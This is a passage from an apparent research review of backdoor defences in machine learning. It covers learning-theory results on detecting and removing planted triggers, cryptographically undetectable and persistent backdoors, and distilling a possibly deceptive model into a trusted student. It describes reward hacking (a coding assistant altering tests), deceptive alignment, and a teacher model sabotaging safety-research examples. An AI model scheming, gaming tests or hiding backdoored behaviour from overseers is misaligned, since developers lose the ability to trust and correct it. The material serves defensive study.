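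Theorem 6.3 gives conditions under which the list is almost certain to be the same for every permitted suspect model. All inputs must be equally likely, and a function whose nonzero coefficients all have size at least τ must fit the labels with an average squared error of at most ε₀, where ε₀ ≤ (τ/6)². The suspect model must meet the same error bound. Its coefficients then differ from the function's by at most 2√ε₀ ≤ τ/3, so they have size at least 2τ/3 where the function's are nonzero and at most τ/3 where they are zero. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can distinguish these two cases.

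For one-bit outputs, Corollary 6.5 limits the share of wrong answers to (τ/12)². With τ = 1/2 this is about 0.17%, so the 1% illustration lies outside the paper's guarantee. The limit falls quickly as the correct function comes to depend on more bits, as the AND function shows:

| Bits in the AND | Smallest nonzero coefficient | Wrong answers permitted in the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 in 576 |
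| 5 | 1/16 | 1 in 36,864 |
| 10 | 1/512 | about 1 in 38 million |
| 20 | 1/524,288 | about 1 in 40 trillion |

If the correct function depends on only log₂ n of the n input bits, a defender can easily find those bits using a suspect model that meets the limit, and can then clean the model in polynomial time. Learning such a function from random examples alone takes time that grows roughly like n^(log n) with a well-known method, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists.

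### Local mitigation for linear and polynomial functions

The local methods apply to functions with numerical inputs and outputs. Suppose the correct answer is nearly a linear function of n numbers, and inputs are spread evenly over a convex region (one that contains the line segment between any two of its points). The defender wants a clean answer for an input x\* that the attacker may have corrupted. The defender draws a random point x, then another point x′ on the line from x\* through x. A linear function changes at a constant rate along this line, so its values at x and x′ determine its value at x\*. The defender repeats this with many pairs of points and takes the median of the results.

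The second point, x′, must be chosen carefully because the suspect model is only known to be accurate on points drawn evenly from the whole region. Picking x′ evenly along the line would put it near x\* too often. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume lies within half the radius of the centre. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore pick the distance r from x\* with a probability density proportional to r^(n−1). Each of the two points, considered on its own, is then evenly distributed over the region, so the attacker cannot corrupt many such points without making the model visibly inaccurate.

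Theorem 7.1 guarantees an answer within δ of the correct linear function at every x\*, with a failure probability of at most 4e^(−s). The defender chooses s and makes at most 640·s queries. Setting s = 10 gives at most 6,400 queries and a failure probability of about 0.02%, whatever the value of n. The defender needs no labelled examples, whereas learning the function from scratch would take a number of labelled examples proportional to n.

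However, x and x′ are usually close together and far from x\*, so extending the line magnifies errors by a factor of order n. The theorem therefore requires both the labels and the suspect model's answers to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of inputs. To get an answer within 0.1 when n is 1,000, both must be accurate to within 0.000005. The attacker can also still choose exactly where the answer falls within the permitted error.

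The defence in Theorem 7.7 removes this control on average, but it requires some labelled examples and a stronger assumption, that any noise in the true labels is symmetric around zero and unrelated to the input. The defender compares the suspect model with the labelled examples, estimates the systematic shift that an attacker could have introduced, and subtracts it. For large n, about √n × ln n examples are enough to keep the answer within δ/n^(1/10), provided the starting model is accurate to within δ/n on at least 90% of inputs.

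Theorem 7.12 extends the basic method to polynomials of degree k, using k + 1 points on each line. The suspect model's error must now be at most δ/(4(80nk²)^k) on all but a fraction 1/(20k) of inputs. For a cubic function of 100 numbers (k = 3, n = 100), that is about 10¹⁵ times smaller than the error the defender will accept, a ratio close to the relative rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

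The costs of the four results are as follows, where O(·) means "at most proportional to":

| Correct behaviour | Kind of mitigation | Labelled examples | Queries to the suspect model | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero Fourier coefficients of at least τ (Theorem 6.3) | Global | O((s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − ε₀))) | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | Polynomial in n, 1/τ, s and 1/(ε₁ − ε₀) |
| Linear (Theorem 7.1) | Local | None | O(s) | O(sn) |
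| Linear, with harmless noise (Theorem 7.7) | Local | s | 2s | O(sn) |
| Polynomial of degree k (Theorem 7.12) | Local | None | s(k + 1) | s times a polynomial in n and k |

### Averaging over nearby inputs

An older defence relies on smoothness instead of a particular formula. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers backdoors that an attacker triggers by changing an input slightly, for example by altering the last digits of the amount on a loan application. The defender makes several copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise of width σ to each, runs the suspect model on them and averages the outputs.

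Two nearby inputs have similar sets of noisy copies, so the model's average outputs over those sets are similar too. For any model whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, even a malicious one, moving an input by a distance r changes the exact average by at most e√2 × r/σ, or about 3.84 × r/σ.

The averaged model is accurate only if the correct function is smooth as well. The theorem assumes that the correct function's output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, and that inputs are spread evenly over some region. Averaging then adds at most 2Lσ√n to the mean error. If n is 10,000, L is 0.001 and σ is 1, the mean error rises by at most 0.2, and an attacker who moves an input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.38. If the attacker moves the input by more than about 0.52, the bound exceeds the whole range of outputs and guarantees nothing. Raising σ to 5 extends this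 distance to 2.6, but the added error could then be as high as 1. The defender can, however, measure the actual loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Smoothing also fails to guarantee a correct answer on an input that the attacker picked in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that an attacker could corrupt the model on that input's whole neighbourhood. The averaged output would then be wrong there, and the neighbourhood could be too small to affect average accuracy. Their own local methods avoid this problem by querying points from across the region.

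### Models with no room to memorise

Restricting the class of functions a model can learn can also stop a backdoor from getting in through the training data. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give the example of an attacker who adds a special character to some spam emails, labels them "not spam" and puts them in a spam filter's training set. The filter needs spare capacity to learn this exception without changing its behaviour on ordinary emails.

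They call this spare room memorisation capacity. Let h\* be the correct function, and take k separate, non-empty sets of inputs. The class can memorise these sets if, for each of the 2^k ways of assigning one label to each set, some function in the class produces those labels and still agrees with h\* on ordinary inputs with probability 1. The capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. To study backdoors, they count only sets of inputs that carry the attacker's mark. The capacity is at most the VC dimension d, and it can be much smaller.

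Manoj and Blum prove that a poisoning backdoor exists if this capacity is at least 1, and that no backdoor can meet their conditions for success if it is 0. If the capacity is k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on d and the desired success rate but not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned examples may be a tiny share of a large training set. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates this criterion.

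The capacity of linear classifiers can be zero or positive, depending on the data and the classifiers allowed. If inputs have 1,000 features but ordinary data varies in only 50 independent directions, an attacker can use the other 950, so the capacity is at least 950. If ordinary data fills a convex region that spans every dimension and the decision boundary must pass through the origin, the capacity is 0. This is because such a classifier, if wrong at one point, is also wrong on a region around it, where ordinary examples will sometimes fall.

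Regularisation can help by removing a model's spare capacity. One theorem assumes that a linear classifier separates the clean data with a margin (a gap on either side of its boundary) and that the attacker's mark moves inputs by no more than that margin. A learner that limits the size of its weights accordingly cannot fit both the clean examples and enough poisoned ones. Its training loss therefore stays above zero, which the defender can take as a sign that the data may be contaminated.

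These results assume that the attacker can only add training examples, so they do not cover someone who trains the model or edits its weights. They also assume that the class contains the correct function and that the learner fits its data as well as possible. An attack counts as successful only if it works no matter how much clean data the learner collects. A capacity of zero therefore does not rule out a backdoor that causes a few errors on ordinary inputs and survives because the training set is too small to reveal them.

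### The price of assuming a simple task

The Fourier method amounts to distillation into a restricted class, with the suspect model as teacher and a student that can represent only a few large coefficients. The local methods do something similar for one answer at a time, using a straight line or a polynomial as the student. These methods protect the defender on inputs the attacker chose, even against backdoors that no efficient test can detect. But the student cannot reproduce any behaviour outside its class, whether an attacker planted it or the task requires it.

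This kind of defence needs some restriction. Goldwasser and colleagues consider tasks in which the correct label of every input is an independent random bit, so knowing the label of one input doesn't help predict another. For these tasks, ordinary learning from a number of examples proportional to k + q could replace any method that cleans a model using k labelled examples and q queries. They also cite a 2009 theorem by Feldman, which implies that querying a model gives no general advantage over random examples when the inputs can have any distribution. This is why their own theorems require evenly spread inputs. Real tax filings would not meet this condition, even if the right decision were nearly linear.

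Language is much further from these conditions. Prompts are not evenly spread over all strings of characters, and nobody knows a small class of functions that includes one that answers them well. Much of what a coding assistant must learn also comes up rarely, such as a command that behaves differently in one version of an obscure library. The AND of 20 bits shows the same difficulty on a small scale. It is true on only about one input in a million, so a model that always answers "false" is almost perfectly accurate, and on ordinary inputs the correct rule looks like that model with a backdoor added. Manoj and Blum cite experiments suggesting that learners have to memorise rare examples to do well on realistic data, so making a student too simple to hold a backdoor may also prevent it from doing its intended task well.

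## The case that distillation fails in the worst case

When nobody can name a simple function close to the intended behaviour, a defender needs a method that works on whatever function the suspect model computes. Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast method can do this in general if two cryptographic assumptions hold. Their Theorem 5.5 concerns circuits of polynomial size, which cover practically every neural network because running a network takes a limited number of logical operations.

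### What Theorem 5.5 rules out

A Boolean circuit combines n input bits through AND, OR and NOT gates to produce one output bit. Its size is polynomial if the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The theorem uses the same game as Theorem 4.1, except that the defender must now finish in polynomial time. The result is:

If one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exist, then for every polynomial p, no polynomial-time defender can guarantee a win with probability 1/2 + 1/p(n).

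An efficient defender's guaranteed advantage over a coin toss shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed inverse power of n as n grows. The attacker needs to change the function on only one of the 2ⁿ equally likely inputs, so the disagreement rate ε is 2⁻ⁿ.

A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game. Suppose n is 100 and a million bits are enough to describe any circuit in the class. The VC dimension d is then at most a million, and ε is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. By the bound behind Theorem 4.1, the unlimited defender loses with probability at most 15dε, or about 10⁻²³. The suspect function therefore contains enough information to expose the trigger, but no efficient method can extract it. Theorem 5.5 describes what happens as n grows, so it gives no exact figure for n = 100, which would depend on how hard the underlying cryptography is to break at that size.

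### The two assumptions

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is the usual candidate, since a computer can do it quickly but nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but encryption and digital signatures depend on them. Cryptographers can use them to build pseudorandom functions, in which a short secret key fixes an output for every input. To anyone who lacks the key and the time to try every possible key, the outputs look like independent coin tosses.

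An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing the function it computes. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. For example, one program might check whether a number is even by looking at its last digit, and another by dividing it by two and looking at the remainder. If the programs are the same size, nobody could feasibly tell after obfuscation which method was used. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2021 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai, which gives an efficient obfuscator if several well-studied problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. "Efficient" here means that it runs in polynomial time, which can still be far too slow for practical use.

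### The proof as a chain of pairs

The attacker's original function f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. The proof needs a kind whose key can be "punctured" at a chosen input. A punctured key still gives the correct output everywhere else, but the output at the chosen input looks like a coin toss even to someone who holds the punctured key. The proof then compares four pairs of a function and an input:

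1. f with an ordinary random input x.
2. f with the trigger x\*.
3. g with x\*, where g computes the same function as f but uses a punctured key and stores the correct answer for x\* separately.
4. f\* with x\*, where f\* is like g except that the stored answer is wrong.

The defender must tell pair 1 from pair 4. Pairs 1 and 2 have exactly the same distribution, because the trigger is itself a random input and f does not depend on it. Pairs 2 and 3 contain different programs for the same function, so the obfuscator makes them indistinguishable. Pairs 3 and 4 differ only in the stored answer, and someone with the punctured key cannot tell the correct answer from the wrong one.

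The small differences along the chain add up to a small total. If a detector's alarm rate changes by at most one in a billion at each of the last two steps, it changes by at most two in a billion overall. The detector therefore raises an alarm almost equally often for an innocent pair and a backdoored one.

### What follows for a student

Christiano and colleagues state Theorem 5.5 as a result about detection, not distillation, but some consequences for distillation follow from it and from the definitions.

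A student trained only on the teacher's outputs cannot learn the function f in the proof, because predicting f on new inputs noticeably better than chance would show that the outputs were not pseudorandom. The student will therefore disagree with its teacher on about half of all ordinary inputs, and an alarm based on disagreement would go off on all of those. Ensembling would not help, since a majority vote among students that predict at chance is also no better than chance.

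The defender could also use the teacher's weights. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, studies this kind of distillation. The distiller receives a complete description of a source model f and random inputs from an unknown distribution D, and must find a model g in some target class for which

P( g(x) ≠ f(x) ), with x drawn from D,

is small. Boix-Adserà calls this PAC-distillation, by analogy with PAC learning. It is possible whenever PAC learning is, because the distiller can ignore the weights and use only the labels.

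Access to the source model's weights can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose that distillation from one finite or countable class into another can reach any desired accuracy with enough samples. Boix-Adserà proves that a number of samples proportional to log(1/δ)/ε then suffices, where ε now stands for the permitted error and δ for the probability of failure. For an error of 0.1% and a failure probability of 1%, this is about 4,600 times a constant, however complicated the classes are. The proof does not supply an efficient algorithm, and the result does not apply when the target class is too small to match the source model. Boix-Adserà cites a 2011 proof that in some such cases no finite number of samples is enough to find a student close to the best available.

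PAC-distillation also measures error only on average over ordinary inputs, so a student can meet the definition perfectly and still have the backdoor. If the target class contains the teacher, the distiller can return an exact copy of the teacher. A defender who uses the weights therefore needs another reason to expect that the student will not inherit the backdoor.

For the functions in Theorem 5.5, no efficient method can provide this. Suppose a method turns any suspect function into a student. Let a be the probability that a student of f agrees with f on an ordinary input. Let b be the probability that a student of f\* disagrees with f\* on the trigger, and so gives the original answer there. A defender who raises an alarm whenever student and teacher differ wins the game with probability (a + b)/2. By Theorem 5.5 this cannot noticeably exceed 1/2, so

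a + b ≤ 1 + a negligible amount.

A student that agrees with its teacher on 99% of ordinary inputs can therefore correct at most about 1% of triggers, and one that agrees on 99.9% can correct at most about 0.1%. The same limit applies to pruning, added noise and every other efficient repair, because the argument does not depend on how the method produces the student. Theorem 5.5 limits removal as well as detection, but only for functions as hard to analyse as those in its proof.

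### When the trigger is not random

This holds even though the attacker must accept a random trigger. Without that restriction, distillation can also fail on functions that are easy to learn. The defence behind Theorem 4.1 works only if triggers are rare in the inputs the defender samples.

Suppose a coding assistant writes unsafe code whenever a request mentions a software library released after its training ended. The training data contained almost no such requests, so ε was tiny when the developer measured it. A year later, a defender collects this month's requests for distillation, and 5% of them mention the new library. A sample of 200 requests then contains ten triggers on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 0.004%. Nearly every student trains on bad answers, so a vote among them would not remove the behaviour. Using old requests would keep the triggers out, but the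 students would then have no training on how to answer the new ones.

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, described a related problem in its May 2025 agenda. Learning theory usually guarantees success on all but a small share of inputs and treats the failures as randomly distributed. The worst case for safety is an advanced model that can control where the failures occur. A system with a 0.1% failure rate would fail on 1,000 of a million requests. A thousand random mistakes in routine code might do little damage, but the same number could be disastrous if the model made them only on requests that involve passwords or payments.

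### Backdoors that resist detection or further training

Theorem 5.5 gives the defender a particular input to check. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues on undetectable backdoors instead considers a defender who examines a model without such an input. A backdoor there comes with a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can change the model's output on any input by altering that input slightly.

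Their most general result covers defenders who can query the model but not see its weights. The attacker can use digital signatures to backdoor any classifier so that no efficient algorithm without the key can find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Even if the key's holder showed the defender backdoored inputs on request, the defender could not make a new one.

Two other results hold even when the defender can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but they apply only to two particular kinds of network with a single hidden layer. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. This is also a problem for certifying that a model is robust against small changes to its inputs. If such a backdoor exists for a training method that always produces robust models, a model with a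 weakness near every input can look exactly like a robust one.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this kind of result to deep networks in July 2026. Their theorem covers feedforward networks, in which information passes through the layers in one direction, under three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses its input.
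- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values in a digital image.

Here the holder of the key can change any input substantially while the output stays unusually close to the original. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, provably no efficient algorithm can find such a pair of inputs without the key.

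"Statistically undetectable" means that the honest and backdoored training methods produce almost the same distribution of models. Even a defender with unlimited computing power can tell them apart only by a small margin. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the margin is about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. For example, compressing a million numbers to 100 would give a margin of around 1% before those factors. The 2022 results did not guarantee that a backdoor would stay hidden from such a defender.

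This does not contradict Theorem 4.1, which also gives the defender unlimited computing power, because the two theorems concern different tasks. In the game, the defender receives an input and must decide whether the suspect function treats it abnormally. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the task of deciding whether anyone tampered with the training. An honestly trained network of this kind also contains pairs of distant inputs with unusually close outputs, but nobody knows where they are, whereas the attacker has the advantage of knowing one such pair.

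These undetectability results do not show that a backdoor is hard to remove. Goldwasser and colleagues considered a client who tries to disrupt any backdoor in a suspect model by training it a little further with gradient descent. They prove that their signature-based backdoors persist through such training. An attacker can plant such a backdoor in any classifier, so further gradient training cannot be a general remedy. They left open how far the backdoors in their single-hidden-layer networks could also be made persistent.

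| Result | Task | What the defender has | Limit on the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 5.5, Christiano and colleagues | Runtime detection, and by inference removal | Full description of the function and one input | Polynomial time |
| Signature-based backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues | Detection | Queries to the model | Polynomial time |
| Backdoors in single-hidden-layer networks, Goldwasser and colleagues | Detection | Weights and training data | Polynomial time |
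| Persistence, Goldwasser and colleagues | Removal | The model, to train further | Gradient descent only |
| Deep networks, Bogdanov and colleagues | Detection | All the weights | None |

Distillation into a fresh student may work where further training of the old model fails. No efficient algorithm can find an input on which a signature-based backdoor changes the answer, and querying the model to collect a distillation set is an efficient algorithm. The teacher's answers will therefore almost certainly match the clean model's. A student trained from scratch on those answers alone is practically the same as a student of the clean model, so the attacker's key gives no special control over it.

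Goldwasser and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their result if the attacker cannot put backdoored inputs into the distillation set. The student must also be able to learn the task from outputs, which a student of the function in Theorem 5.5 could not do. The student may also have ordinary weaknesses of its own, which an attacker could look for without a key.

Something similar holds for the 2026 result. Suppose the defender trains a student that satisfies the same three conditions but has a newly drawn random first layer. The attacker's pairs of inputs depend on the teacher's first layer, so the student's outputs for each pair would almost certainly be an ordinary distance apart. The student would have other pairs with unusual distances, but nobody would know them.

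### Would ordinary training produce such a model?

Nobody would want to use the function in the proof of Theorem 5.5. Its answers look random, and the attacker chose it because it is impossible to learn. Someone who wants to sell a backdoored coding assistant has to start with a function that writes good code, and a student could learn much of that function from examples. A useful model could still have a small part that behaves like the function in the proof, and the theorem would apply to triggers that affect that part.

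Christiano and colleagues think their construction is unlikely to arise in ordinary training. Gradient descent would have to produce both a pseudorandom function and an obfuscated program with one altered answer. Bogdanov and colleagues describe constructions that rely on indistinguishability obfuscation as inefficient and far from practical. They also discuss a 2024 extension of the theory to a class of neural networks and language models, in which even honestly made models must contain obfuscated circuits. A defender would have good reason to suspect a supplier who delivered such a model.

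This reply is weaker against less formal kinds of obfuscation. Researchers already struggle to understand how trained networks compute their answers, even though nobody designed the networks to be unreadable. Christiano and colleagues consider it much more plausible that training would obscure a model in this looser sense. Theorem 5.5 does not prove that such a model is impossible to defend, because its proof needs an obfuscator that meets the exact definition. But failing to meet that definition does little to help a defender who cannot understand the network.

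The reply also does not apply to the 2026 result. The networks in that theorem do not need obfuscated programs, and an attacker can train them normally except for how the first layer's random numbers are generated. The theorem's conditions still exclude many networks in current use, including language models whose first layer changes during training.

### Access to the training record

A defender may also know how the model was produced. In the proof of Theorem 5.5, anyone with the original, unpunctured key could detect x\* with one extra calculation, by computing the correct answer there and comparing it with the answer from f\*. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the record of a model's training might similarly help detect deceptive alignment. The developer has the training data and can save the weights at many stages, which might be enough to recognise a trigger even if the finished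 model is unreadable.

Nobody has proved that this works for neural networks, which is one reason to study the proposed games that let the defender see the attacker's computation. The idea is most promising when the developer trains the model and keeps the record, because no outside attacker could then falsify that record.

Even a detailed training record may not reveal a backdoor planted by an untrusted supplier. In the 2022 constructions for single-hidden-layer networks, the attacker uses the correct data and training algorithm, and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor stays undetectable even after the attacker reveals those numbers along with the finished model. No efficient test can distinguish the numbers from truly random ones, so the defender needs evidence of where they came from.

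Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several ways to ensure that the random numbers are sampled correctly. The client could supply them, the supplier could prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers could generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. The supplier would also have to prove that it carried out the training as agreed, which takes considerably more work than the training alone. Such proofs suit a client who already knows which algorithm and data to use and only needs someone else's computers. They are much harder to apply when the client also relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model.

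### Defence without learning

Theorem 5.5 applies to the class of all polynomial-size circuits, and smaller classes can be much easier to defend. Theorem 6.1 of Christiano and colleagues concerns decision trees. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and branches left or right on its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The theorem assumes that all inputs are equally likely and that the number of leaves is at most polynomial in n.

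The defender runs the suspect tree once on the input x′, counts the questions on the way to the leaf, and flags x′ if there are too many. This takes about as long as using the tree normally and needs no student or sample of other inputs.

The reason is that deep leaves are rare. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so a tree with s leaves sends at most a share s × 2⁻ᵏ of inputs to leaves at depth k or below. Now suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in the original tree and at depth k\* in the backdoored one. Every input that shares the bits on both paths also gets different answers from the two trees. These inputs make up a share of at least 2^−(k + k\*), which cannot exceed ε. Therefore

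k + k\* ≥ log₂(1/ε).

At least one of the two leaves must be deep. The attacker chose the original tree before seeing the random trigger, so the leaf in the original tree is probably shallow, in which case the leaf in the backdoored tree must be deep.

Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 10⁻¹². Then the two depths add up to at least 40. If the defender flags every input that reaches depth 20 or more, at most about 0.1% of ordinary inputs raise a false alarm. A missed trigger would have to reach depth 21 or more in the original tree, which has a probability of at most about 0.05%.

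Learning the tree would take far longer. Christiano and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm that learns such trees from random examples alone, even when all inputs are equally likely. An efficient algorithm exists if the learner can choose its own inputs, as a defender with the suspect tree can. The defender could therefore also use the learning defence from Corollary 5.2, but would have to evaluate the tree many times instead of once.

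Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if it uses the way a function computes its answer. Another of their examples takes the unlearnable random functions from their counterexample to the converse of Corollary 5.2 and gives each one a special case for a single input. An attacker can then always make a valid backdoor by changing the special case. But the special case is written in the function's description, so a mechanistic defence only has to check whether the input x′ matches it.

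Neural networks do not usually come in such a readable form, but distillation can sometimes produce one. Boix-Adserà gives an algorithm for networks that implicitly compute a decision tree. It requires that each of the tree's intermediate steps, such as "bits 3 and 7 are both 1", can be computed as a weighted sum of the network's internal values. If all inputs are equally likely, the algorithm recovers an equivalent tree in polynomial time. By comparison, the best general guarantee for learning a tree from random examples is a running time that grows like n^(log s), where n is the number of input bits and s is the number of leaves. Boix-Adserà also extracted trees from deep networks trained on decision-tree tasks.

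If a backdoored network met these conditions, the algorithm would copy the backdoor into the tree, because the tree is equivalent to the network. The algorithm would therefore fail to remove the backdoor. However, the defender could then apply the leaf-depth test to the tree and catch most random triggers. Neither paper proposes this combination, but it shows how a student that copies its teacher's faults can still be useful if it is easier to inspect.

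A mechanistic defence can fail if the attacker writes the same function differently. Thomas Read found an example in Boolean formulas. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two of its n bits are both 1, and the backdoored formula differs from it only on the input 11…10. If the backdoored formula is written in the obvious way, one part switches on only when the first n − 1 bits are all 1. With 50 bits this happens on about one random input in 560 trillion, so a defender could easily notice that part. Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate. A defender might have to rewrite the formula before checking it, but Theorem 5.5 implies that no efficient rewriting can work for all circuits.

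Christiano and colleagues hope that a mechanistic defence against deceptive alignment could recognise the process by which a model concludes that training is over. They expect this to work better than training a student, which might itself become deceptive. The defence would look for a mechanism that is active on triggers and inactive on most ordinary inputs. However, a deceptive model might check on every input whether it is still in training, in which case the mechanism would always be active. A rarely active mechanism may also be harmless, as when a coding assistant uses its knowledge of an old programming language. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have few examples of mechanistic defences.

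### Searching for the trigger, and the open problems

Another approach is to search for inputs that would make a model misbehave. In *Eliciting bad contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) consider a model that behaves well in one context but would behave badly in a related one, and ask for a method of finding the second context. Once someone has found it, running the model on it and reading the output is enough to confirm the problem. They think finding it will probably require access to the model's internal workings, and report that none of the approaches they discuss works yet.

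They mention distillation only as a way to save computation. In their example, a model trained through debate, where models argue against each other, might systematically avoid a certain kind of counterargument. If finding such cases takes a lot of computing power, developers could run the search occasionally and distil the results into policies and classifiers that need little computing power to run. The search would still have to find the bad behaviour before distillation could spread the benefits.

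UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* lists several questions in this area as unsolved, including when defence against backdoors is possible and whether further training can remove them. The 2022 persistence result answers the second question for one type of backdoor but not for backdoors in general. UK AISI also asks for a way to plant undetectable backdoors that imposes less structure on the network than the 2022 method did. The theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues partly meets this request, though it has conditions of its own.

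Another open problem is to find a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Decision trees do not settle it, because nobody has shown that they are hard to learn. Christiano and colleagues suggest circuits whose depth grows logarithmically in n as a candidate. These are hard to learn under a standard cryptographic assumption, but nobody knows whether they are defendable. Christiano and colleagues also conjecture that one-way functions are enough to construct some class with both properties, though perhaps not a natural one.

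Future tools might show a model as a small circuit that calls on other processes nobody fully understands. Most encryption needs large circuits, so UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* includes a question directly relevant to Theorem 5.5, which is whether the existing hardness results would still hold if the top-level circuit had to be small. If they did not, a defender might be able to find a backdoor in the small circuit without understanding the rest of the model.

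## The practical case for distilling into a model that is trusted

A developer who distils its own model can choose what goes into the distillation set and can start from a student it already trusts. The game behind Theorem 4.1 includes neither choice. Greenblatt's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, a 2025 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a defence that uses both.

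### Choosing the student and the distillation set

Suppose a company has a model that could do much of its research, but the company worries that the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company also has a weaker model, perhaps an older one or one with random weights, and is confident that this model is not seriously misaligned. The company runs the strong model on many tasks, throws away the records that look suspicious, and trains the weak model to imitate the rest. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the student would usually be about as large as the teacher and should end up with nearly all of the teacher's abilities.

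The company hopes that the strong model's abilities will transfer to the student and its bad tendencies will not. To make the strong model capable, the company had to use whatever training data and tasks worked best, even if some of them also taught bad habits. The strong model can then easily produce demonstrations on any inputs, so the company can pick tasks that bring out the abilities it needs and avoid those that bring out the bad habits. This helps most when one part of the original training caused the bad habits and the student can learn the abilities without that part.

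Greenblatt's main example is a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The student is the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, which had only learned to predict text. Greenblatt thinks this distillation takes very little compute compared with the reinforcement learning.

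Reinforcement learning may give a model only one score for an attempt 5,000 tokens long, whereas a student that imitates the attempt has a target for every token. The student already has everything the teacher learned before reinforcement learning began, so it only has to learn what reinforcement learning added. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning puts so little information into a model that training a small set of added weights can closely approximate its effect.

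Distilling what a model learned in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, takes more compute. Greenblatt does not know whether a developer could match the base model of GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model, by distilling from it with a fifth of its training compute. Where distillation takes little compute, the developer can try several distillation sets and compare the students, if it can measure which is safer.

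### The example of reward hacking

A model reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a coding assistant might change the tests so its faulty program passes. Suppose a developer can make a model capable enough only by training it on tasks where it often reward hacks. Greenblatt worries that this reward hacking could lead to deceptive alignment, which he calls "scheming".

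The developer may be unable to filter out the hacks during the original training. Many attempts are partly hacks and partly useful work, so the model would also lose some of its abilities if the developer dropped them. Reinforcement learning also makes any hack that gets past the filter more common, because the hack earns a high score.

Reducing reward hacking is easier once training is over. The developer can fine-tune the model (train it briefly on new examples) until it rarely hacks on a chosen set of tasks. This may not remove the deceptive alignment, but it gives the developer cleaner demonstrations to distil into the base model. If the model still hacks in 2% of a million demonstrations and a filter catches 90% of the hacks, about 2,000 remain, or 0.2% of the distillation set. The base model imitates fixed demonstrations and earns no reward for hacking, so nothing makes this share grow.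 If hacking caused the deceptive alignment, the distilled model may not develop it.

Greenblatt also hopes, more speculatively, that the student might learn to imitate a mixture of deceptive agents instead of becoming one agent with a consistent plan, because many different deceptive agents would behave identically on the distillation set. Some agents in the mixture would have poor plans, which the developer could catch. The developer could then train the student to imitate people or a weaker trusted model, and restore its abilities with a little reinforcement learning. However, the reinforcement learning might bring the deceptive behaviour back. The student might also imitate its teacher so exactly that it reproduces the teacher's rare failures.

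### How the proposal could fail

The distillation set may contain bad examples that are too subtle for the filter. Greenblatt imagines a filter in which a cheap AI model checks everything and people judge the hardest cases. If the developer needs the student to do safety research, the set may have to include examples of it, and a deceptive teacher could sabotage those examples in ways that neither the AI model nor the people notice. The teacher could also choose its answers so that training on them corrupts the student indirectly.

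Filtering would not help if the clean examples contained enough information to rebuild the teacher. The exact pattern of a model's answers depends on its internal computation, so a student that matches the pattern closely may develop a similar internal structure and the same safety problems. Greenblatt finds this quite plausible. Experiments on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up its teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, give the idea some support.

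Distillation may also leave the original cause of the misalignment in place, so that the student becomes deceptive for the same reasons as its teacher. Greenblatt thinks this case may be hopeless, and the Alignment Research Center also raises the risk.

He does suggest that the developer could find the subtle bad examples by questioning the student throughout training. At the start of distillation the student is trustworthy but too weak to recognise the sabotage, and by the end it may understand the sabotage but lie about it. There may be a period in between when it understands the examples and will still answer honestly. The developer could also leave the most suspicious examples until late in training.

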